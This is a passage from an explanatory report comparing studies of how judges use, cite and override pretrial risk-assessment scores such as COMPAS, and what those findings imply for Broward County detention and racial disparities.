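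On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges were no more accurate in their overrides than if they had picked cases at random.

The better and weaker judges were similar in age and experience, though few of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. Both groups treated the recorded data similarly but differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after someone else whom a court had released was arrested for a serious violent crime.

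These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judges. But the two studies measured performance differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the tool's recommendations as they were and counted each needless cash bail as an error, which makes a strict tool look worse in a county where most people behave well. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so neither the tool nor the judges could do worse by being stricter. The tools and courts also differed, and ignoring a score does little harm to a judge's decisions if the score barely separates reliable defendants from unreliable ones.

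### How judges explain their use of scores

Averages from court records can't show why a judge follows a score in one case and ignores it in another. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large criminal courts. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of bond hearings in one of the courts.

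The judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive sanctions when they were under pressure. The pressure came partly from the number of cases, with hearings typically lasting about five minutes, partly from public scrutiny of their decisions, and partly from the law, which requires judges both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions.

If judges cite a score mainly when it supports a decision they already favour, the score may change how they explain detention more than how often they order it. It could also make detention easier to order, because a number looks more objective than a judge's impression. Interviews can't show which happens more often. Esthappan also chose the courts partly for convenience, and the judges who agreed to talk may not be typical. Still, the account fits Albright's theory that judges use the tool as protection against criticism.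 In Kentucky that protection made it safer for judges to release people, whereas Esthappan's judges used it to defend severe decisions.

Judges can truthfully report frequent agreement with a tool that has had almost no influence on their decisions. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a tool's recommendations. But Dane County's judges agreed with the tool in 70% of the cases where they never saw it.

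### What applies to Broward

The finding most likely to apply to Broward County is that judges move modestly towards a tool's advice. It would be equally unusual for COMPAS to have had no effect there or for judges to have simply followed it. It is harder to infer whether the scores increased or reduced detention. The results from Utah and Dane County show that this depends on how strict the judges would have been without the scores, which can't be determined from ProPublica's data because everyone in it had a score.

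The timing of the data is another reason for caution. Broward began scoring people in 2008, almost five years before ProPublica's data start. If the effect had faded as quickly as in Travis County, Cowgill should have found no effect. Either it faded more slowly in Broward, or the labels kept some influence after the novelty wore off.

The results on race carry over least well. Travis County's study didn't examine race, and the Dane County trial used a tool with different inputs. *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments*, a systematic review, found 21 articles on whether 13 tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. Many compared the periods before and after adoption, which raises the same difficulty as in Bahl and colleagues' study. For Broward, one can at least calculate how much a given effect of the scores on detention would widen the racial gap. If a medium or high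 score made detention 10 percentage points more likely for everyone who received one, the 24-point gap between Black and white defendants in the share receiving those scores would add 2.4 points to the gap in detention (0.24 × 10). The increase would be larger if judges gave those scores more weight for Black defendants, and one can't rule that out from the scores alone.

Angelova and colleagues' result on overrides doesn't prove that Judge Hurley was wrong to prefer his own judgement. It applies to a tool that predicted better than most of the judges who used it. Broward's failure-to-appear score hardly distinguished people who scored 3 from people who scored 8, so overriding it probably did little harm. Their method also needs many judges who receive similar cases, and in Broward one judge decided most cases.

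Broward's records might still allow a better test. In 2010, some defendants missed their COMPAS interviews because of jail lockdowns and shift changes, which had nothing to do with the defendants themselves. If the sheriff's office logged those interruptions, researchers could compare the defendants who missed interviews because of them with people arrested on the same charges a day earlier or later.
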